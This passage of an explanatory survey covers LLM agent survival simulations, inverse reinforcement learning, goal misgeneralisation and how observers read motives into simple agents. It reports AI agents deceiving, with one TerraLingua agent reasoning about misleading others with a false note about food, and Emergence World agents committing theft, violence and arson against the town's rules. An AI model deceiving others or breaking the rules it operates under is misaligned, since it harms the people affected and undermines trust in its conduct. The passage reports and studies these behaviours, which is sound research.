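| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable. The totals support this, with universal agents surviving in 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. But kin-focused agents did best where food was plentiful, and reciprocal agents did no better there than selfish ones. Kin-focused agents also did best in most runs when the researchers repeated this setting with Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. In the other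 settings, the gap between universal and reciprocal agents was only one or two runs.

The kin-focused agents succeeded partly by accepting help from universal agents and using the surplus to help their own families. When food was scarce, selfish agents attacked one another because they identified others of their type as competitors. The researchers call this "self-purging" and note that they did not write it into the prompts.

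However, the agents could see one another's moral types in these runs, and GPT-5-mini had learned from human text what to expect of a selfish person. The attacks may therefore reflect what people have written about selfishness. The researchers could test how much the label mattered by giving agents the same instructions under a neutral name, such as "type D".

### Sharing, stealing and a false warning

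*TerraLingua*, a March 2026 study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, uses a world closer to Sugarscape, a wrap-around grid of 50 by 50 cells with a collision constraint. The 20 original agents start with 50 units of energy, and no agent lives longer than 100 steps. Agents can reproduce, give energy to a neighbour or take it from one, and leave written notes that others can read and edit. The agents run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model from January 2025.

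Agents shared energy in every version of this world, and conflict, deception and killing were rare. The researchers had expected a bias towards cooperation and tried to offset it by giving most agents personality traits, including different degrees of honesty and dominance. They attribute the agents' behaviour to the later stage of training, in which developers use people's ratings to make a model more helpful. Developers therefore train a model to imitate human text and also select which kinds of human behaviour it will readily imitate.

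When agents did fight, they described it in moral terms. One agent announced that it was taking energy "in self-defense" after another had tried to take energy from it.

A third agent left a note warning that there was little food in the south. Its written reasoning included the words "to mislead others into thinking the south is sparse". This comes closer to lying than anything the light-emitting robots did, because the agent described the false belief the note was meant to create and how the agent would benefit. The written reasoning may not have caused the action, but it shows that the model can produce a plan to deceive without being instructed to.

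Attacks in Gathering increased as apples became scarce, but TerraLingua mostly showed the opposite. With plentiful food, its logs contained about 9 records of aggression per 100 agents, more than in any scarce world except the one where agents could not read one another's notes, which had about 12. The researchers suggest that well-fed agents had the resources to defend territory. They also interacted often, which gave them more opportunities for conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the aggressive acts in the logs, so these figures depend on what it classified as aggression.

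The prompt affected survival more than the food supply did. Under the standard prompt, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average. When the prompt encouraged creativity, agents wrote many more notes, neglected food and hardly ever reproduced. Their populations lasted only 108 steps, barely longer than the 100 steps a single agent can live. A few words about creativity were therefore enough to override any survival instinct the model may have.

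### Crime in Emergence World

Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, from May 2026, is a social simulation in which agents must earn energy to stay alive. The company put ten agents into each of five identical virtual towns for 15 days. The agents had jobs, diaries and a town hall where they voted on proposals. They could die by running out of energy or through a council vote (Euronews, 2026). The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but agents were still able to punch, intimidate and set fires.

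| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town died out after about four days |
| Mixture of models | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |

These figures come from one run that the company considers representative. The company ran each town several times and reports that the overall pattern was consistent, but it makes no causal claims about the models.

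The GPT-5-mini agents died because they did too little to obtain energy. The same model hunted, gathered and raised families in the study by Zhou and colleagues, who prompted every agent to maximise survival and reproduction. The two worlds differ in many other ways, but the contrast makes it unlikely that this model pursues survival regardless of its prompt.

Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town, though they had committed none when living only with each other. Emergence AI concludes that safety depends on the whole group of agents as well as on each model. Deepak Akkil, the researcher who created the towns, told Shaastra (*How AI agents' societies evolve*, 2026) that one agent's hug led to more hugs within the hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. Each agent's prompt can include what others have recently done, so seeing others' crimes could plausibly make a peaceful model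 less peaceful.

Much of the coverage was about the models' characters. Fortune (2026) contrasted Claude's stable democracy with the crime and extinction in Grok's town. *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported the makers' view that the models had had time to evolve distinct personalities. However, the company says the agents accumulate memories, diaries and records of relationships, and mentions no further training. If there was none, any new "personality" would exist in the text an agent carries forward.

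Shaastra also spoke to two outside specialists about agent societies in general. Adam Binksmith, co-founder of the non-profit AI Digest, thinks agents' long-term behaviour needs close study now that people hand them whole tasks. He compares his project, in which 15 agents work together on real computers, to an ecosystem that an anthropologist might visit, and does not regard it as a controlled experiment.

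The behavioural scientist James He, whose company simulates public opinion with language models, worries more specifically that the models learn from the internet, where people treat one another very differently than they do in person. An agent that threatens its neighbours may therefore be imitating how people argue online, which makes it a poor guide to how people behave when food runs out.

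## What can be inferred about an agent's goals from its movements

Most foraging agents leave only a record of their movements, so an observer has to infer their goals from where they went. A language model can also write down reasons for its moves, but those reasons may not have caused them.

The formal version of this task is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a policy and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy from a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed the inverse method partly as a way to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

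### Working backwards from moves to rewards

The basic method assumes that the agent always makes the best possible move. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each cell. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's main theorem, which says that a policy is optimal exactly when every alternative action a satisfies

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

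Here P gives the probabilities of where the agent goes next under its policy, and Pₐ gives them for action a. The expression (I − γP)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each cell onwards. The condition therefore means that no other move would lead to a higher expected total.

Take a corridor of three cells, in which the agent always moves right and then stays at the end. With γ at 0.9, the theorem reduces to two conditions, R₃ ≥ R₂ and 0.9R₃ + 0.1R₂ ≥ R₁. Very different rewards satisfy both:

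| R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | What the agent would want | Fits the track? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Only the last cell | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Both ends, but the last cell more | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The last two cells equally | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Only the first cell | No |

An agent that gains nothing anywhere has no reason to prefer one move to another, so every policy is optimal for it, including the one observed. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule out this explanation for an agent's movements.

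Some of the other ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two lists differ only in their units and starting point.

An experimenter can remove the remaining ambiguity by changing the environment. To distinguish between the goals in the first two rows of the table, we could wall off the last cell and put the agent in the middle. An agent that likes both ends will go left, while one that wants only the last cell has no reason to go either way.

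We could then measure how much the agent likes the first cell. Suppose it must choose between going there for certain and taking a passage that leads to the last cell with probability p, and otherwise to the middle one. It has to stay wherever it arrives. An agent with rewards of 0.5 for the first cell, 0 for the middle and 1 for the last takes the passage when p exceeds 0.5. If each trial halves the range of possible values, ten trials narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size.

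Amin and Singh proved that if an experimenter can choose any rules of movement, a small, logarithmic number of environments is enough to recover an agent's reward as fully as possible, unless the agent has the same reward everywhere. But some environments reveal more than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two environments where a reward learned in the first also works in the second, but not the reverse.

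### Agents that make mistakes

Real foragers don't always make the best move. A common remedy is to assume that they make better moves more often. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the same model of this, in which the probability of choosing action a in situation s is

π(a|s) = e^Q(s,a) / Σ e^Q(s,b)

The sum runs over all the available actions b, and Q is the long-run value of an action. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the agent chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time, and it does the same if the values are 12 and 11. Even an observer who knew every choice probability could therefore learn only the differences between values in each situation. One solution is to fix the reward of one action in advance, for instance by assuming that standing still earns nothing, but the agent's behaviour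 cannot confirm that assumption.

This model still assumes that the agent is trying to get what it wants and is fairly good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward R plus a "planner" p, which turns the reward into a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. The proof is one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

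Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify an agent's goals by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour. If a reward and a planner explain a policy, so do the opposite reward and a planner that reverses that reward, and describing this second pair takes only a few extra characters of code. Other explanations are simple but useless, such as that the agent wants nothing and follows its policy anyway, or that it wants only to make exactly the moves it makes.

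People's biases are complicated, so the explanation of a person's behaviour that we would consider reasonable is probably longer than the useless ones, and a preference for simplicity would count against it. To choose it, we need assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and we cannot get these from observation alone.

### One forager and four explanations

A forager that keeps returning to a cell where it found food may be seeking food, seeking the cell itself, or following a fixed route regardless of where it leads. It may also want to avoid food but consistently fail to.

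We can make three changes to its world. We can move the food to another cell within the forager's view, or block the side from which it usually enters the cell, leaving a way round. We can also put a rival on the cell and leave other food in view. The four explanations lead to these predictions:

| Explanation | Food moved | Usual entrance blocked | Rival on the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks food | Goes to the food | Goes round | Goes to the other food |
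| Seeks the cell | Goes to the old cell | Goes round | Waits beside the cell |
| Follows a fixed route | Goes to the old cell | Pushes against the barrier | Pushes against the rival |
| Avoids food badly | Goes to the food | Goes round | Goes to the other food |

Moving the food distinguishes an agent that seeks food from one that seeks a particular cell, and blocking the entrance distinguishes a cell seeker from an agent that follows a fixed route. A rival in the cell provides another test, because two agents cannot occupy the same cell. An agent that wants the cell itself should wait for it to become free, even when it can see food elsewhere.

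Moving the food can show whether a forager seeks food or a particular cell, but only if the forager can see the food in its new place. Otherwise, a food seeker with a memory will also go to the old cell, because it expects food there. Its movements depend on what it believes as well as what it wants.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a network to distinguish beliefs from preferences in simulated pedestrians, who chose among 24 destinations and sometimes wrongly believed that one was closed. The network compared each pedestrian's long-term habits with their recent trips. If a pedestrian stopped going to a favourite place, this suggested that they believed it was closed. But the network's training examples included the true beliefs and preferences, supplied by the simulator, and Doering and colleagues do not claim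 that behaviour alone would have been enough.

Neither the tests in the table nor further tests of the same kind can distinguish a forager that seeks food from one that tries to avoid it but is bad at doing so, because both explanations predict the same move in every situation. For a Sugarscape agent, the difference may be only one of notation. A program that looks for the highest amount of sugar makes the same moves as one that puts a minus sign before each amount and looks for the lowest.

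The difference matters if someone wants to help the agent. A helper will bring the forager food if it thinks the forager wants food, and take food away if it thinks the forager is trying to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without further assumptions, a helper has no policy that is safe under every possible reward. Whatever it does, some reward makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible case.

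An agent following the more elaborate rule "go to visible food, otherwise go to where you last ate, and walk round obstacles" would also pass every test in the table. It would have the goal of reaching food in the behavioural sense, but we cannot tell from the tests whether anything inside it represents food as an outcome to aim for.

It is also hard to tell whether an agent is trying to influence others. A forager that walks away from food when a rival is watching may be hiding the food's location, or it may just have a habit of moving away from rivals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is more likely to be following a learned habit than trying to change the owner's mind. We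 could test foragers as we could the light-emitting robots, by checking whether the behaviour continues when no rival is watching.

### Predicting behaviour in a new world

Sometimes an observer only needs to know what an agent won't do, not everything it wants. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked when an observer can use an agent's past behaviour to rule out an action in a changed environment. They generously assumed that the agent has a model of the world that correctly predicts the results of its actions in the familiar environment, that it always chooses the best action according to this model, and that the observer can see how well each action turns out.

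Suppose a forager can go east or west, each trip either succeeds or fails, and a rival is sometimes absent. We now remove the rival permanently. In this simple case, we can be sure that the forager will not go west only if

P(east succeeds and rival absent) + P(west fails and rival absent) > 1

We take the probabilities from the familiar world. If the rival was absent there 80 per cent of the time, the two terms might be 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 1.3, so we can rule out going west. If the rival was absent only 40 per cent of the time, neither term can exceed 0.4. Their sum is then at most 0.8, and we can't rule out either direction, however long our record of past behaviour is.

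Past trips when the rival was absent may not be enough to predict which way a forager will go if we remove the rival. The rival may have stayed away only in certain seasons, and the season may have determined which direction had food. One forager may have learned that the rival's absence is a sign of the season and does not itself affect the food supply, while another with the same record may have learned that it does. Because their models differ, the two foragers may choose different directions once we remove the rival.

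Watching an agent in several altered environments narrows the range of models it could have, which makes its behaviour easier to predict. But Bellot and colleagues proved that we can't rule anything out if the agent knows that part of its world has changed without knowing how.

They also considered an agent that has learned to pursue a substitute for visible success. Predictions then depend on how closely the substitute matches visible success in the familiar world. In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, whose difference in expected success must lie between −1 and 1. If the observer knows the AI's true objective, the AI's behaviour shows that it estimates this difference to be at least −0.4. If the AI may instead be pursuing a substitute that matches at least 90 per cent of visible successes, the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing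 about how the substitute relates to visible success, the minimum falls to −1, so the behaviour provides no information.

### Alike in training, different afterwards

When a forager returns to a cell that has always contained food, its movements don't show whether it is seeking the cell, the food or both. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same problem using a hypothetical agent that could have learned to go to doors or to red things.

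In a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a maze earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right-hand corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent often went to the corner anyway. It could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, so it had kept its skill but was using it to reach the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

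In another experiment, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. There were more chests than keys during training, so every key was useful. In the test there were more keys than chests, and the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

In the first experiment, seeking the cheese and seeking the corner earned the same rewards throughout training. The designers had specified the reward correctly, so the wrong goal came from the choice of training mazes and from whatever made the corner easier to learn.

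A language model can also be drawn to useless keys, although its training was very different. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text maps of grid worlds. The model had to reach a marked square, one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the square.

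The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another world, two equally short paths led to the square, and only one had a key on it. The model picked up this useless key in 67 per cent of runs. A model with no preference between the paths would have done so in about half. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of what it learned in training, for example about games.

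They also rotated and reflected the maps, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, which is good evidence that it wasn't following a fixed route or favouring one direction. This makes its attraction to keys more informative, because the model otherwise responded to features that mattered for the task.

### Evidence from inside the agent

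If two explanations predict the same movements, researchers may still be able to distinguish them by examining the agent's internal workings. The agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* live in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 cells with lakes, predators and patches of food that run out. Each agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 cells. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, drink and energy above half their maximum. Its network is recurrent, so some activity carries over from one step to the next and can serve as memory.

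In a new arena, the agents first explored in widening loops from their starting point. They then travelled directly between patches they had found. They preferred patches they had visited recently or where they had seen more food, and avoided those where they had met more predators.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* acknowledges that movements alone can hardly show whether an agent is planning. An agent on its way to food could have planned the route, be deciding each step from memory, or be following a simple rule. The researchers therefore recorded the activity of the network's 512 recurrent units and fitted a decoder, a formula that uses this activity to predict the agent's past and future positions. They fitted it on the first three-quarters of each episode and tested it on the rest. The decoder did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and in the future.

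The evidence that the agents use memory is stronger than the evidence that they plan. Agents with no recurrent network did much worse at the task, as we would expect if memory was useful. But an agent's future position can be predictable without a plan, for instance if it tends to keep walking in the same direction. The researchers compared the decoder that predicted future positions only with a baseline that used the agents' average displacement. A harder test would compare it with a prediction based on the agent's current position, heading and recent path.

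The designers had also trained these networks to output their own position relative to the starting point. When the designers removed this objective, the decoder no longer did better than chance, and the agents foraged worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The internal record of position therefore depended on the added objective, and agents in small arenas did not need a record that this decoder could read.

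Arghal and colleagues looked for a map of the grid inside their language model by training a small network, called a probe, to predict each cell's contents from the model's internal activity. The probe was right for about 70 per cent of cells. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls.

The decoded map can help us tell whether an agent made a bad move because it was not pursuing the goal or because it had a mistaken picture of the world. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map.

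Some of these matches would happen by luck, because on open ground two of the four moves usually bring an agent closer to any given square. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 87 per cent of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to reducing a blurred map to one exact position for the agent and one for the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several possible positions, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

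They also found signs of planning. A decoder used the model's activity from before its written reasoning to predict the next five moves, and was correct in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guesses. With activity from after the reasoning, the decoder was much better at predicting the next move (66 per cent, up from 42 per cent) but worse at predicting five or more moves. Reasoning seems to have shifted the model's activity towards the immediate choice and away from the longer route.

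A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test for use, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once and at certain points in the text. Replacing activity in a single layer at the points where they had decoded the map with probes had no effect. We therefore don't know whether the map they decoded is the one the model used to choose its moves.

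The prompt had also told the model which square to reach. Finding that square in its activity shows that the model kept track of its assigned destination, which it would need to do whether it had goals of its own or was only following instructions.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed that an agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its actions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) explains the proposal with a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. The mouse scores lowest for goal-directedness if it moves at random, and highest if it always makes the one best move towards the cheese.

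We can express such a score in bits. Suppose that one of a forager's four moves is best at every step and that the forager chooses it 90 per cent of the time, dividing the rest equally among the other three. Someone who knows nothing about the forager gives each move a probability of 25 per cent. Someone who knows its goal and its reliability gives the best move 90 per cent and each of the others 3.3 per cent. The average improvement in prediction is

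0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.033/0.25) ≈ 1.37 bits per move

The maximum is 2 bits, for a forager that never makes a mistake.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no score of this kind can be objective. If the grid has no cheese, no move is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering. The proposal gives a score of zero here, which we can sensibly read as a lack of evidence rather than proof that the mouse has no goal.

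The objection about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want any cheese, this piece of cheese, an end to its hunger, or even to stop others from eating. We could test for the last of these by placing two pieces at equal distances from the mouse, with a rival beside one. A mouse that only wants to eat should take the uncontested piece, while one that wants to deprive its rival should head for the other. But each answer leads to a more detailed question, and the list of possible goals never ends.

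Goals are also harder to infer when other agents are present, because the best move for one mouse depends on what the other will do, which may depend on what it expects the first to do. Working out the best move quickly takes too much computation to be feasible. Even in simple cases, a measure that ignores rivals can give the wrong answer. For example, a forager that has learned to step aside because the update rule favours its rival would look uninterested in food.

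Rajcic and Søgaard don't expect to find goals by looking inside agents either. They trained up to 1,000 very small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's connection weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence against the probes that Arghal and colleagues used, because those probes use a network's activity during a task, not its fixed weights.

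In their view, a score describes how well a particular model fits an agent, rather than a property of the agent alone. They propose watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations, including how well it persists when conditions change, without first deciding what the agent's goal is.

People who measure goals by their predictive power can accept much of this. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, they would probably reply that assumptions about goals are useful simplifications and that the measures are one tool among others. Rajcic and Søgaard have no strong objection to this reply, as long as researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures in suitable settings.

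Bellot and colleagues argue that describing an agent in terms of goals and beliefs can help us predict its behaviour. For example, if we say that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, we can predict how it might behave as the climate changes, without knowing what happens in its brain. To separate an agent's goals from its abilities, Tom Everitt and colleagues first estimate what a language model can do, then measure how fully it uses those abilities for a task. According to Arghal and colleagues, this work found that goal-directedness differed measurably from performance and was consistent across tasks.

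The score depends on which goals and environments the observer compares, but anyone who makes the same comparison will get the same result. While the food is in its old cell, "seeks food" and "seeks the cell" both score 1.37 bits per move for our forager. If we move the food and the forager heads for the new place just as reliably, "seeks food" still scores 1.37 bits and "seeks the cell" scores close to zero. But the definition is based only on how well an agent's actions fit the pursuit of a goal, so it already excludes the forager that tries to avoid food but does so badly.

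## When people see morality in simple agents, and whether they should

When news sites called DeepMind's agents aggressive, Loukides replied that we learn nothing from the experiment. That argument was about the agents, but psychologists have also studied the observers. Since the 1940s, they have shown people films of moving shapes, which look much like a foraging simulation, and asked them what is happening.

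### A film of three shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film about two and a half minutes long. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. The figures were cardboard cut-outs.

The researchers asked 34 students to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The others described the shapes as living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story.

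A further 36 students received instructions to treat the shapes as people. They then answered questions about each one's personality:

| Shape | Description | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Large triangle | Aggressive, mean or bullying | 97% |
| Small triangle | Brave or defiant | 47% |
| Small triangle | Clever or sly | 36% |
| Disc | Timid or dependent | 75% |

These percentages are weaker evidence of what people see unprompted, because the questions were leading. One was why the two triangles fought. But nearly all the students in the first group had reported a fight without that hint.

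A few students thought the small triangle and the disc had provoked the large triangle by teasing it. They still tended to call it a bully, probably because of one episode in which it pinned the small triangle against a wall and kept hitting it.

The students had good reason to agree. According to The Psychologist, Heider wrote in his 1983 autobiography that he had planned the film with a pair of lovers or friends and an intruding bully in mind. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* repeated the test 75 years later with 66 viewers and 32 new films, which were also designed to depict social plots. Foraging simulations differ from these films because their plots are not planned.

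A better comparison is with the 44 students who saw Heider and Simmel's film backwards. They too were told to see the shapes as people, and 42 did, but they disagreed about the story. One saw a man struggling with Fate, another a prisoner escaping execution, and a third two parents quarrelling over a child. Some thought the large triangle was a coward, while others thought it was a bully or a good businessman. When the movements have no planned plot, observers may still see characters, but we should expect them to agree less about which one is the villain.

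### Which movements look like motives

Heider and Simmel traced the students' descriptions to a few combinations of movements:

| What the shapes do | What viewers see |
|---|---|
| One touches another and stops, and the other moves off in the same direction | Hitting |
| A shape and the door move together | The shape pushing or pulling the door |
| One follows another without touching it | Chasing or leading |
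| One approaches, and the other moves away before they touch | Attack and escape |

Viewers judge who is responsible largely by timing. In the reversed film, the small triangle appeared to hit the large one. When the order of events doesn't show who is responsible, viewers rely on the rest of the story. For example, they saw the door as passive because it never moved on its own. When the small shapes followed the large triangle in the reversed film, four students saw them chasing it and five saw it leading them.

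In a grid world where agents take turns, if one agent steps towards another and the other then steps away, a viewer will probably see the first as the aggressor. If the order of moves is fixed, the agent listed first in the program may look like the aggressor again and again, even if both agents have the same policy.

Later researchers isolated individual cues. Tremoulet and Feldman (2000), in *Perception of Animacy from the Motion of a Single Object*, showed people a single small shape that changed speed and direction once. The shape seemed more alive when the changes were larger. An agent searching at random turns all the time, so it may look alive for this reason alone.

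In *The Psychophysics of Chasing* (2009), Gao, Newman and Scholl asked people to find a "wolf" disc pursuing a "sheep" among identical discs that moved at random. People found the wolf easily when it headed almost straight for the sheep, but did much worse when it pursued the sheep less directly. In *The Wolfpack Effect* (2010), Gao, McCarthy and Scholl showed that people also see pursuit where there is none. Viewers saw a pack hunting a disc when arrow-like shapes moved at random but always pointed at it. People who steered the disc themselves tended to avoid the shapes that pointed at it.

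Observers can therefore miss a real pursuit or see one where there is none. A programmer could make foragers look hostile, without changing their policy, by drawing them as arrows that face their nearest neighbour.

Names have a similar effect. The post *When artificial agents begin to outperform us* describes a simulation with agent types such as "cooperators" and "free riders". The abstract of the underlying study warns against attributing intelligence to systems that follow rules. The post, by the study's author, nevertheless says that the agents became stable under high stress "only by abandoning individuality".

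### Fear and aggression from two wires

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined machines so simple that we can check such descriptions against the wiring. One has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two rear wheels. Each sensor is wired to a different motor, which runs faster when the sensor detects more light.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead of a vehicle and to its left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right one 4. If each sensor's wire goes to the motor on its own side, the left wheel turns faster. The vehicle swerves right, away from the lamp, and slows down as less light reaches its sensors. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, so the vehicle swerves towards the lamp, speeds up and hits it. Braitenberg described the first vehicle as a coward and the second as aggressive.

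He also considered wires that slow the motors down:

| Effect of light on the motor | Wires | Behaviour near a lamp | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds it up | Same side | Turns away and slows as it leaves | Fear |
| Speeds it up | Crossed | Turns towards the lamp and rams it | Aggression |
| Slows it down | Same side | Turns towards the lamp and stops | Love |
| Slows it down | Crossed | Lingers, then turns away | Exploring |

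Braitenberg concluded that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out its mechanism from its behaviour, and that observers tend to imagine a more complicated mechanism than the real one. Swapping two wires turns a machine that appears to fear lamps into one that appears to attack them, though neither has any attitude to lamps.

Still, the description is useful, because someone who knows only that the second vehicle is "aggressive" towards lamps can predict that it will ram a lamp in a new place. Philosophers disagree about whether useful predictions are enough to justify such words.

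### Does "wants" predict anything?

A single case makes their positions easier to compare. An agent and a rival stand on opposite sides of a cell containing 4 units of food. The agent steps aside, the rival eats, and an observer calls this generous.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires if doing so predicts its behaviour well. He called this the intentional stance. To take this stance, we assume the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly.

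Dennett did not think the intentional stance was useful for everything. Saying that a lectern stays put because it believes it is in the best place in the world predicts nothing we didn't already know. Where the stance works, it lets us see patterns that a purely physical description would miss. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett compares an Earthling, who predicts what people will do from what they want, with a Martian, who calculates the path of every particle. The Earthling's success would look like a miracle to the Martian.

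For Dennett, then, calling an agent "generous" is justified only if it helps predict what the agent does next. A generous agent should give way more readily to a starving rival than to a full one, and should help in other ways when giving way isn't enough. If "it avoids other agents" predicts the agent's moves equally well, calling it generous adds nothing.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter condition for saying that an agent wants something, which it calls a unity condition. The want must unite facts that would otherwise seem unrelated. "It wants food" does this for an animal, which seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells, because no single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. The commentary discusses the condition in connection with Dennett's suggestion that we can treat a thermostat as wanting a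 room to be at 65 degrees. A thermostat closes a switch in the same way every time, so one mechanical explanation is enough. The same is true of an agent that only steps back from any occupied cell.

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a robot that moves forward, scans with a camera and fires a laser at anything blue enough. He concludes that it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", though we would naturally say that it aims to rid the world of blue objects. He tests for that goal by changing what the robot sees. If a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot keeps shooting at the hologram and ignores the projector. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots yellow things and does nothing to remove the lens.

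Dennett could accept the results of these tests, because "wants to destroy blue things" predicts the robot's behaviour badly in the room with the projector. He and Alexander disagree about rooms without a projector. Dennett's view allows the description wherever it predicts well, while Alexander thinks the mistake began when we called it a "blue-minimizing robot".

The same approach works for the agent that steps aside. We could replace the rival with a dummy that cannot eat, or wall the rival off from the food. An agent that still steps aside is probably following a rule such as "make room for anything nearby". We could also place the agent in the only gap through which the rival can reach the food, and see whether it moves.

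In a reply to Alexander's post, Wei Dai proposed a robot that behaves the same way but chooses its shots by predicting their results. It models the world as a two-dimensional grid of coloured cells and prefers grids without blue. Dai asked what this robot really wants, given that the real world is not a grid. A forager's world is a grid, so a forager that made such predictions could have a perfectly accurate model. We could then check its program to see whether it steps aside because it predicts that the rival will eat. The program would be firmer evidence than the forager's movements, which many goals could explain.

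Alexander also imagines giving the robot a human-level intelligence that cannot read its own code or control its actions. After watching its own behaviour, the robot too concludes that its goal is to eliminate blue. Likewise, an agent that describes itself as generous could be guessing from its own behaviour, as an outside observer would.

### Moral agency with and without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, think that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality". On their account, an agent must be:

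- interactive, so that it responds to its surroundings;
- autonomous, so that it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptable, so that it can change the rules by which it does so.

Whether it meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. One example is Menace, a machine of matchboxes and coloured beads that the computer scientist Donald Michie designed to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position in the game, and a bead drawn at random determines the next move. The operator removes beads that led to a defeat and adds beads of the colours that led to a win. An observer who watches only the games sees a player that learns, but one who looks inside the boxes sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace is not adaptable.

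Reward-trained foragers raise the same issue. Their policy changes over many games, but the formula for updating it stays the same. When training stops, a forager without memory is no longer adaptable at either level. An agent that steps aside during training could therefore count as a moral agent, while an exact copy that makes the same move after training could not, which is odd if we want to judge the act.

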